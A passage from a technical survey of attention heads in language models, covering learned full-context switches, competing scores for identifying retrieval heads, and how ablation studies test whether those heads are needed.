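| Layer 12, head 8 | 11% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 50% |
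| Layer 3, head 6 | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0.02% | 0.009% | 0.003% | 0.4% |

Layer 5 head 2 used the full context for 87 to 96 percent of tokens, whatever the task. Layer 3 head 6 used it for less than 0.4 percent on every benchmark, and on MBPP it went more than 29,000 tokens between uses. These two heads fit well with the idea of a fixed division of labour.

Layer 12 head 8 used the full context for half of the tokens in news summaries but for only about one in 525 on commonsense questions. Its rank by average usage therefore depends on the mix of tasks.

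Attention sinks may also explain some of the heavy use. In a text longer than the window, a closed switch prevents a head from attending to the opening marker, so a head with nothing to retrieve may open its switch just to regain its sink. Xiao and colleagues found evidence of a similar problem when they used DuoAttention to identify heads in Mistral-7B. The procedure worked well only when the restricted option included both sinks and recent tokens.

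A head that uses the full context for nine tokens in ten, on every kind of text, behaves much like a head that needs the sink, though retraining may have enabled the heads of OLMo-2 to work without it. Luo and colleagues report how often the switches open, but not which tokens the heads then attend to. Recording the attention weights whenever the switch for layer 5 head 2 opens would help show whether that head still needs the sink, as would adding the first few tokens to the window and retraining.

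### How the penalty sets the level

The 6.7 percent figure also depends on the strength of the penalty. With a window of 128, Luo and colleagues tried three values of λ. The strongest penalty, 0.001, brought usage down to 4.5 percent, with an average score of 94.6 percent relative to the original model. The default gave 11.6 percent usage and a score of 100.9 percent, and the weakest, 0.0001, gave 53.5 percent usage and a score of 101.3 percent. Without GSM8K, the default and weakest penalties both score 98.9 percent.

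Raising usage from 11.6 to 53.5 percent made almost no difference to performance. Luo and colleagues conclude that most full attention is redundant, and for these tasks the result supports them. But it also means that usage doesn't measure how much full attention the model needs. When opening a switch makes little difference to predictions, the penalty decides whether it opens, so a weak penalty may leave many unneeded switches open. Usage of 4.5 percent was too low for some tasks, and the MBPP score fell from 0.156 to 0.132. With a window of 128, this model therefore needed the full context for somewhere between 4.5 and 11.6 percent of decisions to keep its scores on these benchmarks.

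Some methods directly set the share of tokens that use the full context. *LoGo* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models with one switch per token and layer, shared by all the heads in that layer. During training, a controller raises the threshold when more than a target share of tokens use the full context and lowers it when fewer do. In the main experiments the target is 50 percent, and the models matched or slightly outperformed ordinary transformers at sizes from 200 million to 3.3 billion parameters. Because the target determines how many tokens use the full context, about half in these experiments, the switches can show which tokens benefit most from it but not how many need it.

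A penalty can even drive use of the full context to zero when that context is useful. *Learning When to Attend* (Choudhary, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem, called router collapse, in a model where a router controls a switch that adds the output of full attention to that of a local window. When the switch is off, the model doesn't compute full attention, so the next-token loss can't show whether it would have helped. Only the penalty still affects that switch, and over time it turns the switch off for every token. Choudhary and colleagues prevented this by occasionally computing full attention for every token during training. They still multiplied the result by zero where the switch was off, so the model's output didn't change, but the router could now learn from the loss whether full attention would have helped.

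All-or-Here Attention avoids complete collapse, probably because a closed switch still gets some signal from the next-token loss. The method's formula multiplies the window's output by (1 − g), so the gradient indicates whether shrinking that output would lower the loss. But if the code computes only the selected option, as the published formula suggests, training never directly compares the window with the full context for the same token. Some switches could then stay closed even though the full context would have been better.

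### How far the benchmark results go

At a window of 256, scores average 102.5 percent of the original, largely because GSM8K rose from 0.387 to 0.463, or 120 percent of its original score. Without GSM8K, the average is 99.1 percent. CSQA and MultiNews each fell by about 5 percent.

The mathematics score may have risen because of the extra pass through the training data. Luo and colleagues compare their models with the original OLMo-2, which did not get this extra training. It's unlikely that the score rose because the heads saw less text, since GSM8K also improved with a window of 16, when most other scores fell, and with the weakest penalty, when more than half of the decisions used the full context. Giving the original the same extra pass with full attention would show how much of the gain comes from training, and whether the switches lower scores more than the averages suggest.

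The percentages also make losses look smaller on multiple-choice tests. With a window of 16, the model scored 0.368 on MMLU, which is 91 percent of the original's 0.406. But guessing among MMLU's four options would score 0.25, and the model retained only 76 percent of the original's margin over guessing.

The prompts were also short, with average lengths ranging from 332 tokens for CSQA to 2,196 for MultiNews. At the end of an average CSQA prompt, a 256-token window leaves out only 76 tokens. MultiNews, which had the longest prompts, had the highest usage at that window size, at 10 percent.

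Usage of the full context was also low in a study of longer texts, which suggests that short prompts are not the only cause. Choudhary and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, with a switch for each token in each layer that all the layer's heads shared. About 80 percent of tokens skipped the full context, and performance stayed within 3 percent of standard long-context training. In some layers at least 95 percent of tokens skipped it, so long-range reading was concentrated in the other layers. But because the heads shared a switch, the experiment cannot show whether a few heads within those layers were responsible.

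### Routing absorption

Luo and colleagues retrained the whole model along with its routers, so their result shows what context OLMo-2's heads can learn to work without. The heads may have used context differently before, because retraining could have moved the retrieval of distant text from one head to another.

Retraining also raises doubts about what the routers learned. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, argues that when a small gate and a large model train together, the model adapts to whatever mask the gate imposes, until the gate's choices hardly matter. The experiments use gates that score every pair of tokens and reduce the attention between low-scoring pairs. In a 31-million-parameter model trained from scratch, perplexity was 48.73 with learned gates, 49.83 with fixed random gates, and 37.32 without gates.

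The gates were capable of learning more than this. When Aquino-Michaels froze a fully trained model and trained only the gates, perplexity was 37.29 with learned gates and 46.86 with random ones. In a further experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, Aquino-Michaels let the attention weights adapt in some layers and kept them frozen in the rest:

| Layers free to adapt | Perplexity with learned gates | Perplexity with random gates |
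|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 |

The learned gates performed about equally well throughout, while the random gates improved greatly as more of the model could adapt to them.

*Asymmetric Attention Heads* (Zhao, 2026) reports a similar result for windows. Zhao trained models from scratch with windows that varied by head, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Several of these models predicted better than one with full attention throughout. In short runs, however, fixed or random windows could do about as well as windows chosen from the heads' activity. The study is small, and its main results come from a single random seed.

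Neither study shows that absorption happened in All-or-Here Attention. Aquino-Michaels' gates choose among individual tokens, a different task from choosing between a window and the full context. Luo and colleagues also started from a trained model and made only one pass through the data. Learned gates were still far better than random ones in the Qwen3 experiment, which was similarly brief. But partial absorption could still affect which heads become heavy hitters. If a head's switch happened to stay open early in training, further training could have moved retrieval into that head because it had access to distant text. The division of labour would then be real in the retrained model but would be weak evidence about the original.

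Aquino-Michaels recommends repeating the training with random routing as a control. For All-or-Here Attention, each head could keep its overall rate of full-context use but open its switch on random tokens. If the scores stayed about the same, the routers' choice of tokens would not matter much. Shuffling the rates among the heads would test whether it matters which heads use the full context most. Repeating the original training with different random seeds would show whether layer 5 head 2 always has the highest rate. The other option is to freeze the model and train only the routers, which prevents absorption.

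*On-Demand Attention* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used both a frozen model and a random comparison. The model first processes each new token using only the first four tokens of the text and the latest 2,048. A small added network then predicts how much the full context would improve the next-token prediction, and if the expected gain is large enough, the model processes the token again with full attention. On five tasks with 16,000-token texts, Qwen3-1.7B scored 88.96 when it used the full context for about 41 percent of tokens. It scored only 32.79 when a similar share of tokens was chosen at random, so in a frozen model the choice of which tokens get the full context matters a great deal.

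Across five models, average usage was between 32 and 67 percent on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tests, and between 53 and 88 percent on LongBench. These rates are far above 6.7 percent, even though the window is eight times as large as the largest in All-or-Here Attention. The texts were longer, and the frozen models could not learn to do without the full context. The two rates also measure different things, because Feng and colleagues use a single switch for the whole model, so if one head needs distant text, every head gets it. In the retrained OLMo-2, layer 5 head 2 alone would have kept such a switch open for about 90 percent of tokens.

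For the same reason, their experiment cannot show which heads needed the distant text. DuoAttention ranks individual heads in a frozen model, but it gives each head one setting for all tokens. To test whether the original model already had heavy-hitter heads, one could train All-or-Here routers on a frozen OLMo-2, with sinks included in the window and random switches for comparison.

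## Scoring heads by what they fetch

A switch that keeps opening shows that a head uses the full context, but not what the head retrieves from it. To find out, researchers give the model a question whose answer is at a known place in a long text, then score each head on whether it attends to that place. This requires no training or changes to the model. Most claims about "retrieval heads" rest on such scores. There are now at least six, and they often identify different heads.

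### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "retrieval head" and the first score for such heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used the needle test and checked by hand that the model did not know the hidden fact (the needle) from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

For every token the model writes, they find the one position to which a head gives the most attention. The head earns credit if that position is inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is writing. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and gₕ is the set that head *h* copied in this way, then

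retrieval score of h = |gₕ ∩ k| / |k|

Suppose the needle is "Mara left her brass key under the third blue stone", with one token per word, and the model repeats the whole sentence. When the model writes "brass", the head attends most to "brass" in the needle, so that token counts as copied. The same happens for six other words. The remaining three don't count, because the head attends most to the opening marker when the model writes "Mara", to a "the" outside the needle when it writes "the", and to "blue" when it writes "stone". The head has copied seven of the ten tokens, so it scores 0.7.

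A head earns credit based only on where its largest attention weight falls. It gets full credit with 0.10 of its weight on the right token if no other token has more, but none with 0.40 on the right token if the attention sink has 0.45. The score also depends on the wording of the answer, so if the model replies only "under the third blue stone", no head can score above 0.5.

Wu and colleagues wrote three sets of needles, questions and background texts for each model. They tested each set at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 depths from the start of the text to the end. They average each head's score over all 600 tests and call the head a retrieval head if its average is above 0.1.

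The models tested came from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, all now old. Between 3 and 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, 45 to 73 percent scored exactly zero, and the rest copied something occasionally.

A head can average 0.1 by copying a tenth of the needle's tokens in every test, or by copying the whole needle in a tenth of the tests. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues also measured how often each head copied at least one token. In long-context versions of Llama-2-7B and Yi-6B, 12 and 36 heads respectively did so in every test. Weaker heads responded only to certain phrases, such as the name of a park, or only in certain texts.

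The head scores of a base model and its descendants correlated above 0.8, whether later training had extended the context, taught the model to chat or turned it into a mixture of experts (a model that uses only some of its feed-forward networks for each token). Later training therefore seems to keep the base model's retrieval heads. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different pretraining.

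That second figure is less informative than it seems, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads along with all their matrices leaves the model's output unchanged, so we have no reason to expect head 7 in one model family to match head 7 in another, even if both contain the same kinds of heads in the same proportions.

### Counts from newer models

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) counts retrieval heads in four models with a quicker version of the score. The needle is a random five-character passphrase, placed in texts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Bayram runs the model once per text and finds the token each head attends to most at the point where the answer should begin. A head's score is how often that token is anywhere in the needle, and the threshold is again 0.1.

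| Model | Heads | Retrieval heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 47 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 59 | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 | 87 | 8.5% |

The two higher shares are above any that Wu and colleagues found. Differences between the models might explain this, but Bayram's test is also easier to pass, because a head doesn't have to attend to the exact token the model is about to write.

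These percentages count query heads, and the share is larger when counted by groups of heads that share keys and values. Bayram reports that a group with at least one retrieval head has 1.5 on average in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.1 in Qwen2.5-7B. That implies that about 31 of Llama's 256 groups (12 percent) and about 28 of Qwen's 112 (25 percent) contain retrieval heads. Only one Qwen head in thirteen passes the test, but keeping distant text available to all the heads that pass would mean keeping it in about a quarter of the key-value cache.

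### Attention to the right passage

Wu's score gives nothing to a head that finds the right passage but attends to a different word in it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argue that it can miss heads that help the model to paraphrase or reason, and that artificial needles are a poor stand-in for real documents. Their score, QRscore, puts the question after the text and adds up the attention that runs from the question's tokens to the relevant passages:

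QRscore(h) = (1 / |q|) Σₜ Σⱼ a(t, j)

Here *t* runs over the |q| tokens of the question and *j* over the tokens of the relevant passages. If a question has three tokens and a head's attention weights from them to those passages total 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively, the head scores 0.2.

Scoring heads this way requires only data that marks which passages are relevant, without the model writing an answer or the investigator knowing one. Zhang and colleagues used about 70 examples from LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories.

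They then used the sixteen best heads of Llama-3.1-8B to search for relevant passages, ranking each passage by the attention it received. On LongMemEval, the top ten passages included 91.8 percent of the relevant ones, compared with 85.3 percent when the ranking used every head. On a second task, checking claims about books, the heads chosen on LongMemEval put 97.0 percent of the relevant passages in the top five, compared with 95.4 percent for all heads. The smaller gap suggests that part of the advantage on LongMemEval came from choosing and testing the heads on the same kind of data.

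A high QRscore can still belong to a head that attends even more to the wrong passages. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore score the competition between passages. Let s⁺ be the head's attention to the relevant passage, measured as in QRscore, and let sᵢ⁻ be its attention to wrong passage *i*:

CoRe(h) = exp(s⁺ / τ) / (exp(s⁺ / τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ⁻ / τ))

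The constant τ sets how sharply the score responds to differences in attention. With τ = 0.1 and a single wrong passage, a head that gives 0.30 of its attention to the right passage and 0.50 to the wrong one scores 0.12. A head that gives them 0.10 and 0.01 scores 0.71, although QRscore would rank it lower. Tran and colleagues set τ to 0.001 for two of their four models. At that setting, a lead of one percentage point of attention brings the score close to one, so the score becomes roughly the share of questions on which the head gives the right passage the most attention.

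The contrast is only useful if the wrong passages are tempting. Tran and colleagues took 1,000 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each relevant passage with 49 others that a search model had rated as similar to the question. They kept the eight highest-scoring heads, fewer than 1 percent of the total, and used them to reorder search results on BEIR, a collection of search tasks. The table gives the average ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 100:

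| Heads that rank the passages | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Granite-3.2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 47.9 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| Eight best by QRscore | 48.9 | 51.3 | 48.6 | 50.0 |
| Eight best by CoRe | 50.9 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 51.0 |

Eight heads chosen by Wu's score reached 50.0 in Llama-3.1-8B, slightly worse than using every head. The search model that supplied the passages already scored 49.1, so the gains are modest. They are largest where the wrong passages are nearly right. On a duplicate-question task, the CoRe heads of Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.3, all heads scored 78.7, and the QRscore heads scored 74.6.

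Adding more heads soon made the ranking worse. On the questions typed into Google, the best number of CoRe heads was nine in Mistral-7B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. The ranking signal is strongly concentrated, but this is only weak evidence of how many heads the model itself needs to answer.

In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) also measure attention to the relevant passage, but they do so while the model writes its answer rather than while it reads the question. They average this attention over the answer's tokens and call the highest-scoring heads contextual heads. Each question came with 20 documents. Only one contained the answer, and it was placed at one of five positions in the list.

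This timing lets Zhu and colleagues compare right and wrong answers. The top head of Llama-3.2-3B gave the relevant document 0.290 of its attention when the model answered correctly and 0.106 when the model missed a question it could answer from that document alone. They then changed the attention weights directly. When they strongly raised the attention of the top 20 heads to the relevant document, accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.916. When they suppressed that attention, accuracy fell to 0.320, close to the 0.276 the model scored without the document. Raising the attention of up to 20 random heads made almost no difference.

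The model scored even higher with the boosted heads than the 0.847 it scored when given only the relevant document. The experiment shows that these heads strongly influence the answer. Boosting them is not by itself a way to get better answers, because the investigator has to specify which document is relevant.

### Answers that are not copies

Suppose the needle about Mara's key is in English and the question is in German, so the model should write "Stein" where the needle has "stone". A head that attends to "stone" at that step has fetched the right word, but Wu's score doesn't count it because the two tokens differ.

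*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) changes the rule to cover this case. For every token the model writes, a second language model lists the needle tokens which that token translates. A head earns credit if the token it attends to most is on the list, and its total credit is again divided by a number of tokens to give a share. Patel and colleagues call high-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads.

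The method needs needles in two languages and depends on the quality of the second model's matching. Compared with human judgements for English and Chinese, 67 percent of that model's matches were right, and it found 89 percent of the matches it should have. Using a different model for the matching left the list of heads largely unchanged.

These heads matter even when the text and the answer are in the same language. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the top 25 retrieval-transition heads lowered accuracy on two sets of reasoning problems by an average of 37.3 points, while masking the top 25 by Wu's score lowered it by 19.5. In Chinese, however, masking the heads from Wu's score lowered accuracy more on one of the two sets, by 10.7 points compared with 6.7 for the retrieval-transition heads.

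Answers can also differ from the text within a single language. In NoLiMa, a needle test, the model cannot find the answer by matching words and has to work out what the needle implies. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) reports that the best head's score under Wu's rule fell from 0.97 on ordinary needles to 0.03 on NoLiMa. Part of the fall may come from Wu's formula, which divides by the length of the whole needle. NoLiMa answers are two to five tokens long, so this division would keep every head's score low.

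Their own score, LOCOS, measures what a head writes. A token's probability rises with a number called its logit. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the logit of token *y* is the dot product of the running state with a learned vector u_y. A head adds its output to the running state, so the dot product of that output with u_y estimates how far the head pushes the model towards *y*. For the part of the output that comes from position *j*, this is

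φⱼ = aᵢⱼ × (u_y · W vⱼ)

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ the value and W the head's output matrix. LOCOS adds up φ over the n tokens of the needle and subtracts what an average stretch of n tokens contributes in the rest of the N-token text:

LOCOS = Σ φⱼ (needle) − n / (N − n) × Σ φⱼ (rest)

Gema and colleagues give an example with made-up but typical numbers. The answer is "Yuki", and the head gives 0.08 of its attention to "Kiasma", the name of a museum. That token adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". The twelve tokens of the needle together add 4.7, while the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3, an average of 0.23 per twelve tokens. The head's score is 4.7 − 0.23, or about 4.5.

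A head can attend to "Kiasma" and write "Yuki" if a lower layer has already copied the name into the running state at "Kiasma". An earlier head in Claude Haiku 3.5 similarly stored information about Zambia at the word "a". Wu's score would give a head that writes "Yuki" this way no points for it.

A high score means that the needle contributes an unusual amount for its length, but most of the head's effect on the answer may still come from the rest of the text. In this example, the rest of the text pushes towards "Yuki" more than twelve times as strongly in total as the needle does, yet the head scores well because the comparison is per token.

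### Comparing scores by removing heads

To compare LOCOS with Wu's score, Gema and colleagues removed the top heads on each list and tested the model on 800 new NoLiMa questions. They replaced each head's query with its average, so that the head could no longer choose tokens by what the model was looking for. The figures are for Qwen3-8B and measure how closely its answers match the correct ones:

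| 50 heads removed | Score on NoLiMa |
|---|---|
| None removed | 0.401 |
| Random heads | at least 0.358 |
| Wu's score, measured on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Wu's score, measured on ordinary needles | 0.292 |
| LOCOS with attention weights only | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Wu's score is the only earlier method tested, so the results don't show how QRscore or CoRe would have done. The row above LOCOS is a control. Like LOCOS, it compares the needle with the rest, but it uses only the attention weight and ignores what the head writes. The control accounts for much of the improvement over Wu's score, so counting all the attention on the needle, whichever token gets it, helps a good deal even without considering the head's output.

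Across six models, the full version of LOCOS was more reliable than the control but not always stronger. In Qwen3-32B, removing 50 heads chosen by LOCOS left a score of 0.077, compared with 0.346 for 50 chosen by the control. The control did better in Gemma-3-27B, where removing 20 of its heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

The result could be circular, because LOCOS selects heads that push towards the answer, and removing such heads will lower the answer's probability whether or not they retrieve anything. To test this, Gema and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as pushing towards the answer mainly from outside the needle, and performance hardly changed. But a head also gets a negative score if it pushes against the answer from inside the needle, and removing such a head should not hurt performance, so this control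 only partly answers the objection. Better evidence is that removing the top LOCOS heads left performance on simple arithmetic and on recalling facts from memory close to its original level.

LOCOS's advantage over Wu's score is also less consistent on tests other than NoLiMa. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, removing 50 LOCOS heads lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.55 to 0.08. But removing the heads on Wu's list did more damage in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. Across six models and two such tests, removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of twelve cases.

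### How far the lists agree

Zhang and colleagues, Tran and colleagues, and Patel and colleagues each compared their list with at least one other. The last column shows how many heads two random lists of the same length would share on average.

| Lists compared | Model | Length of each list | Heads shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRe and Wu's score | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0 | 0.06 |
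| CoRe and QRscore | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 3 | 0.06 |
| QRscore and Wu's score | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 | 1 |
| CoRe and Wu's score | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 | 1 |
| CoRe and QRscore | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 27 | 1 |
| QRscore and Wu's score | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Retrieval-transition and Wu's score | Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Retrieval-transition and Wu's score | Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 26 | 3 |

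Even two versions of the needle test can pick out different heads. Bayram compared the quick score with a stricter one, which measures attention to the needle from the answer's own tokens. The overlap between the two lists of top-scoring heads, calculated as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, was 22 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 47 percent in OLMo-2-7B. If the lists are equally long, this means that about 36 percent of each list was shared in Qwen and 64 percent in OLMo.

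The scores disagree because they don't all measure the same thing. Random error doesn't explain the disagreement, since a single score gives much the same list of heads each time. Tran and colleagues repeated their selection with questions from biomedicine, finance and fact-checking, and every version kept at least six of the eight heads. Bayram ran OLMo-2-7B at two levels of numerical precision, and 86 of the 91 heads selected at either level were selected at both.

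Part of the difference is probably that the scores measure attention at different times. QRscore and CoRe measure attention from the question, when the model can identify which passage matters, and their lists of 32 heads share 27. Wu's score measures attention while the model writes, when it has to produce the right words. A model could well use different heads for the two jobs.

The data used to calculate a score also affects which heads it picks. Tran and colleagues found that, of the 32 CoRe heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 were also on the list from Wu's score and 27 were on the list from QRscore, so at least 11 heads were on both of those lists. Zhang and colleagues found only eight heads on both lists in the same model. They calculated QRscore from chat histories, while Tran and colleagues used questions typed into Google.

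The scores also pick out heads in different parts of the model. The top CoRe heads of Llama-3.1-8B are in layers 8 to 14 of 32, while the top heads by Wu's score are spread from layer 5 to layer 27. In Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval-transition heads are mostly in the middle layers, while 18 of the top 50 heads by Wu's score are in the last three layers. The top heads by LOCOS are in the last quarter of the layers in all three Qwen3 models. LOCOS may be biased towards late layers, because it counts only a head's direct contribution to the logits and not its effect through later layers.

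Gema and colleagues checked for this bias in two models with a test that includes later processing. They ran the model on a text without a usable needle, inserted one head's output from a run with the needle, and measured how far the answer recovered. The ten heads that restored the answer most were again mostly in the upper layers, but only two of the ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were on the LOCOS list.

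Which heads count as a model's "retrieval heads" therefore depends on the test, and the phrase is safest for the large group that several tests agree on. In Llama-3.1-8B, about half of the top 64 heads by one score are also in the top 64 by another, eight times the overlap expected by chance, so there seems to be a pool of several dozen heads that respond to relevant distant text. Which of them rank highest depends on what the task requires the model to do with the text.

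### Choosing a score, and reading a count

Wu's score suits tasks that require the model to reproduce text exactly, such as quoting a contract or looking up a code. CoRe has the best results so far for ranking documents, but it needs convincing wrong passages. QRscore takes the least work to apply to a new kind of document, since a few dozen questions with the relevant passages marked are enough. The contextual score helps explain why a model got a particular question wrong, because it shows whether the heads attended to the right document when they should have. Retrieval-transition scoring is meant for work across languages, and LOCOS is meant for answers that the model has to infer. Gema and colleagues recommend combining several scores when deciding which parts of the key-value cache to keep, since a head that one score misses may rank high on another.

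All of these scores rank heads, so the number of retrieval heads depends on the threshold chosen. In Llama-3.2-3B, Zhu and colleagues found that 2 of 672 heads (0.3 percent) had a contextual score above 0.2, 37 (5.5 percent) above 0.1, and 113 (16.8 percent) above 0.05. Patel and colleagues set the threshold for Wu's score at 0.01 and attribute that value to Wu and colleagues, who used 0.1. They counted between 183 and 212 retrieval heads in each of three models, or 18 to 26 percent of heads. These counts also include every head that passed in at least one of five languages. Only 84 to 117 heads per model passed in all five.

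Longer texts can lower scores because the relevant passage shares a fixed amount of attention with more text. The top contextual head gave the relevant document 0.555 of its attention when it was the only document and 0.209 when there were 19 others. A threshold chosen for short texts can therefore miss heads that do the same job in long ones. Scores based on the single most-attended token depend less on the exact weights, but they still vary with text length. Bayram's count for OLMo-2-7B ranged from 81 to 95 depending on which text lengths were used.

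A test that scores literal copying misses heads that retrieve meaning rather than exact words, so it undercounts retrieval heads in the broader sense. It also favours models that answer in full sentences taken from the text, because a one-word answer gives heads fewer chances to score. Counts can be compared safely across models only when the needles, text lengths, threshold and form of the answer are the same. The counts from Wu and colleagues and from Bayram differ in at least the needles and text lengths used.

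## Switching heads off to see whether the model needs them

A head can score well on every test of fetching and still be dispensable, because another head may fetch the same text. Investigators check this by ablation, which means removing the contribution of some heads, running the model again and measuring what it can no longer do. Researchers were removing attention heads five years before the term "retrieval head" was coined, and the first results seemed to show that most heads hardly matter.

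### The pruning studies of 2019

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models whose encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, has 48 heads. They gave each head a gate that could switch it off, penalized open gates and kept training the encoder. With 10 heads left, the English-to-Russian model stayed within 0.15 points of its original BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. On film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points. Heads with a recognizable job, such as attending to the next word or from a verb to its subject, were the last to be switched off.

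Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining. They zeroed the encoder heads of an English–French translation model one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 made a statistically significant difference, and removing four of those improved the translations. When they removed many heads together, they could take out only about 20 percent of the translation model's heads, and 40 percent of BERT's, before scores fell sharply.

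Voita and colleagues pruned heads throughout their model and could remove 86 of 144, or 60 percent, for a loss of 0.24 points. The models differ, but retraining is probably the main reason they could remove three times as large a share, because it lets the surviving heads take over from the removed ones. In the pruned encoders, some heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. A head that training can replace may therefore have been useful before pruning. A model trained from scratch with the same 58 heads scored 0.41 points lower than the pruned one, so the extra heads seem to help a model learn even if it can later do without them.

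Michel and colleagues call a head whose removal makes no difference "redundant given the rest of the model". If two heads fetch the same name, removing either one leaves the other to fetch it, so an investigator who tests heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither does anything.

Some of these backup heads are very hard to detect until the main heads are removed. In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, three heads do most of the copying of a person's name to the place where the model has to write it, and earlier research had identified eight backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. A backup outranked an ordinary head only 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the paper then removed the three main heads and ranked the others by how much their importance grew,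 the figure rose to 94 percent.

Self-repair of this kind makes ablation underestimate what a head does. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that some of it may not be repair. One head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. If an investigator removes another head that was promoting that token, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the prediction falls by less than expected even though no head has taken over the removed head's job. From a single removal, an investigator can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that simply responds in proportion to its input.

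The 2019 studies also included little distant text. Voita and colleagues' sentences averaged 24 tokens in one dataset and 8 in the other, too short to test a head that reads three thousand tokens back. The closest thing to retrieval in a translation model is encoder-decoder attention, which fetches words from the source sentence as the model writes. These heads were the hardest to prune in both studies. Michel and colleagues could reduce most layers to a single head, but doing so in the last encoder-decoder attention layer lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points.

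### What to put in a head's place

The simplest ablation multiplies the head's output by zero. The trouble is that zero may be a very unusual value for that head. We can write a head's output on text x as

output(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the average over many texts and δ(x) is what varies from one text to another. Suppose one coordinate of the output is 5.1 when the text contains the needle and 4.9 when it doesn't. Zeroing the head changes this coordinate by about 5, while replacing the output with its average changes it by 0.1. If later layers have learned to expect a value near 5, zeroing may disrupt them badly, and the needle score will fall for a reason that has nothing to do with the needle.

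Mean ablation, which keeps μ and removes δ(x), avoids this. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another text, such as the same document with a different passphrase. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers these two methods because they keep the model closer to its usual state and remove only information that varies between texts. But this means they don't remove information that the texts share. If every text used to compute the average contains the same needle, the average includes the needle's content, and mean ablation leaves it in place.

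*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) zeroes the outputs of a group of heads to test whether a model needs them, and recommends replacing the outputs with averages when the prompts are tightly controlled. The choice doesn't always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Scores fell by an average of 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with averages, compared with 6.0 for five random heads.

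It is also easy to zero the wrong numbers. Most code stores the outputs of a layer's heads side by side, each in its own slice, and then multiplies them all by one output matrix. Every number in the result is a mixture of all the heads, so zeroing a slice of it doesn't switch off a single head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that made this mistake and compared it with a corrected version on GPT-2 small. The effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

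### Controls

Removing enough heads will damage any model, so the result means little without a comparison. Usually, the comparison is with removing the same number of random heads. But retrieval heads cluster in certain layers, and removing heads does more damage in some layers than in others. If the random heads come from anywhere in the model, a difference in damage may be due to the layers instead of the heads. A stricter control matches the number of heads removed from each layer, using other heads from the same layers.

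Huang had GPT-2 small complete sequences of four words that it had just seen, which requires it to find the earlier occurrence and copy the next word. Huang picked the five most important heads on one half of the examples and removed them on the other half. This typically cut the probability of the right word by about a third. As controls, removing five random heads cut it by 3 percent on average, and removing five random heads from the same layers as the selected ones cut it by 5 percent. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind reduced the probability as much as removing the selected heads.

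Even so, the selected heads may not be specialised for copying. Four of the five were in the first two layers, where a removal affects everything that follows. Removing them also made the model worse at arithmetic, and the extra damage to copying was within the range produced by removing random heads. When Huang repeated the test with more examples, the difference shrank further. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, removing the selected heads did hurt copying significantly more. Showing that a head serves retrieval therefore requires a second task that doesn't need retrieval, and removing the head should leave performance on that task mostly intact.

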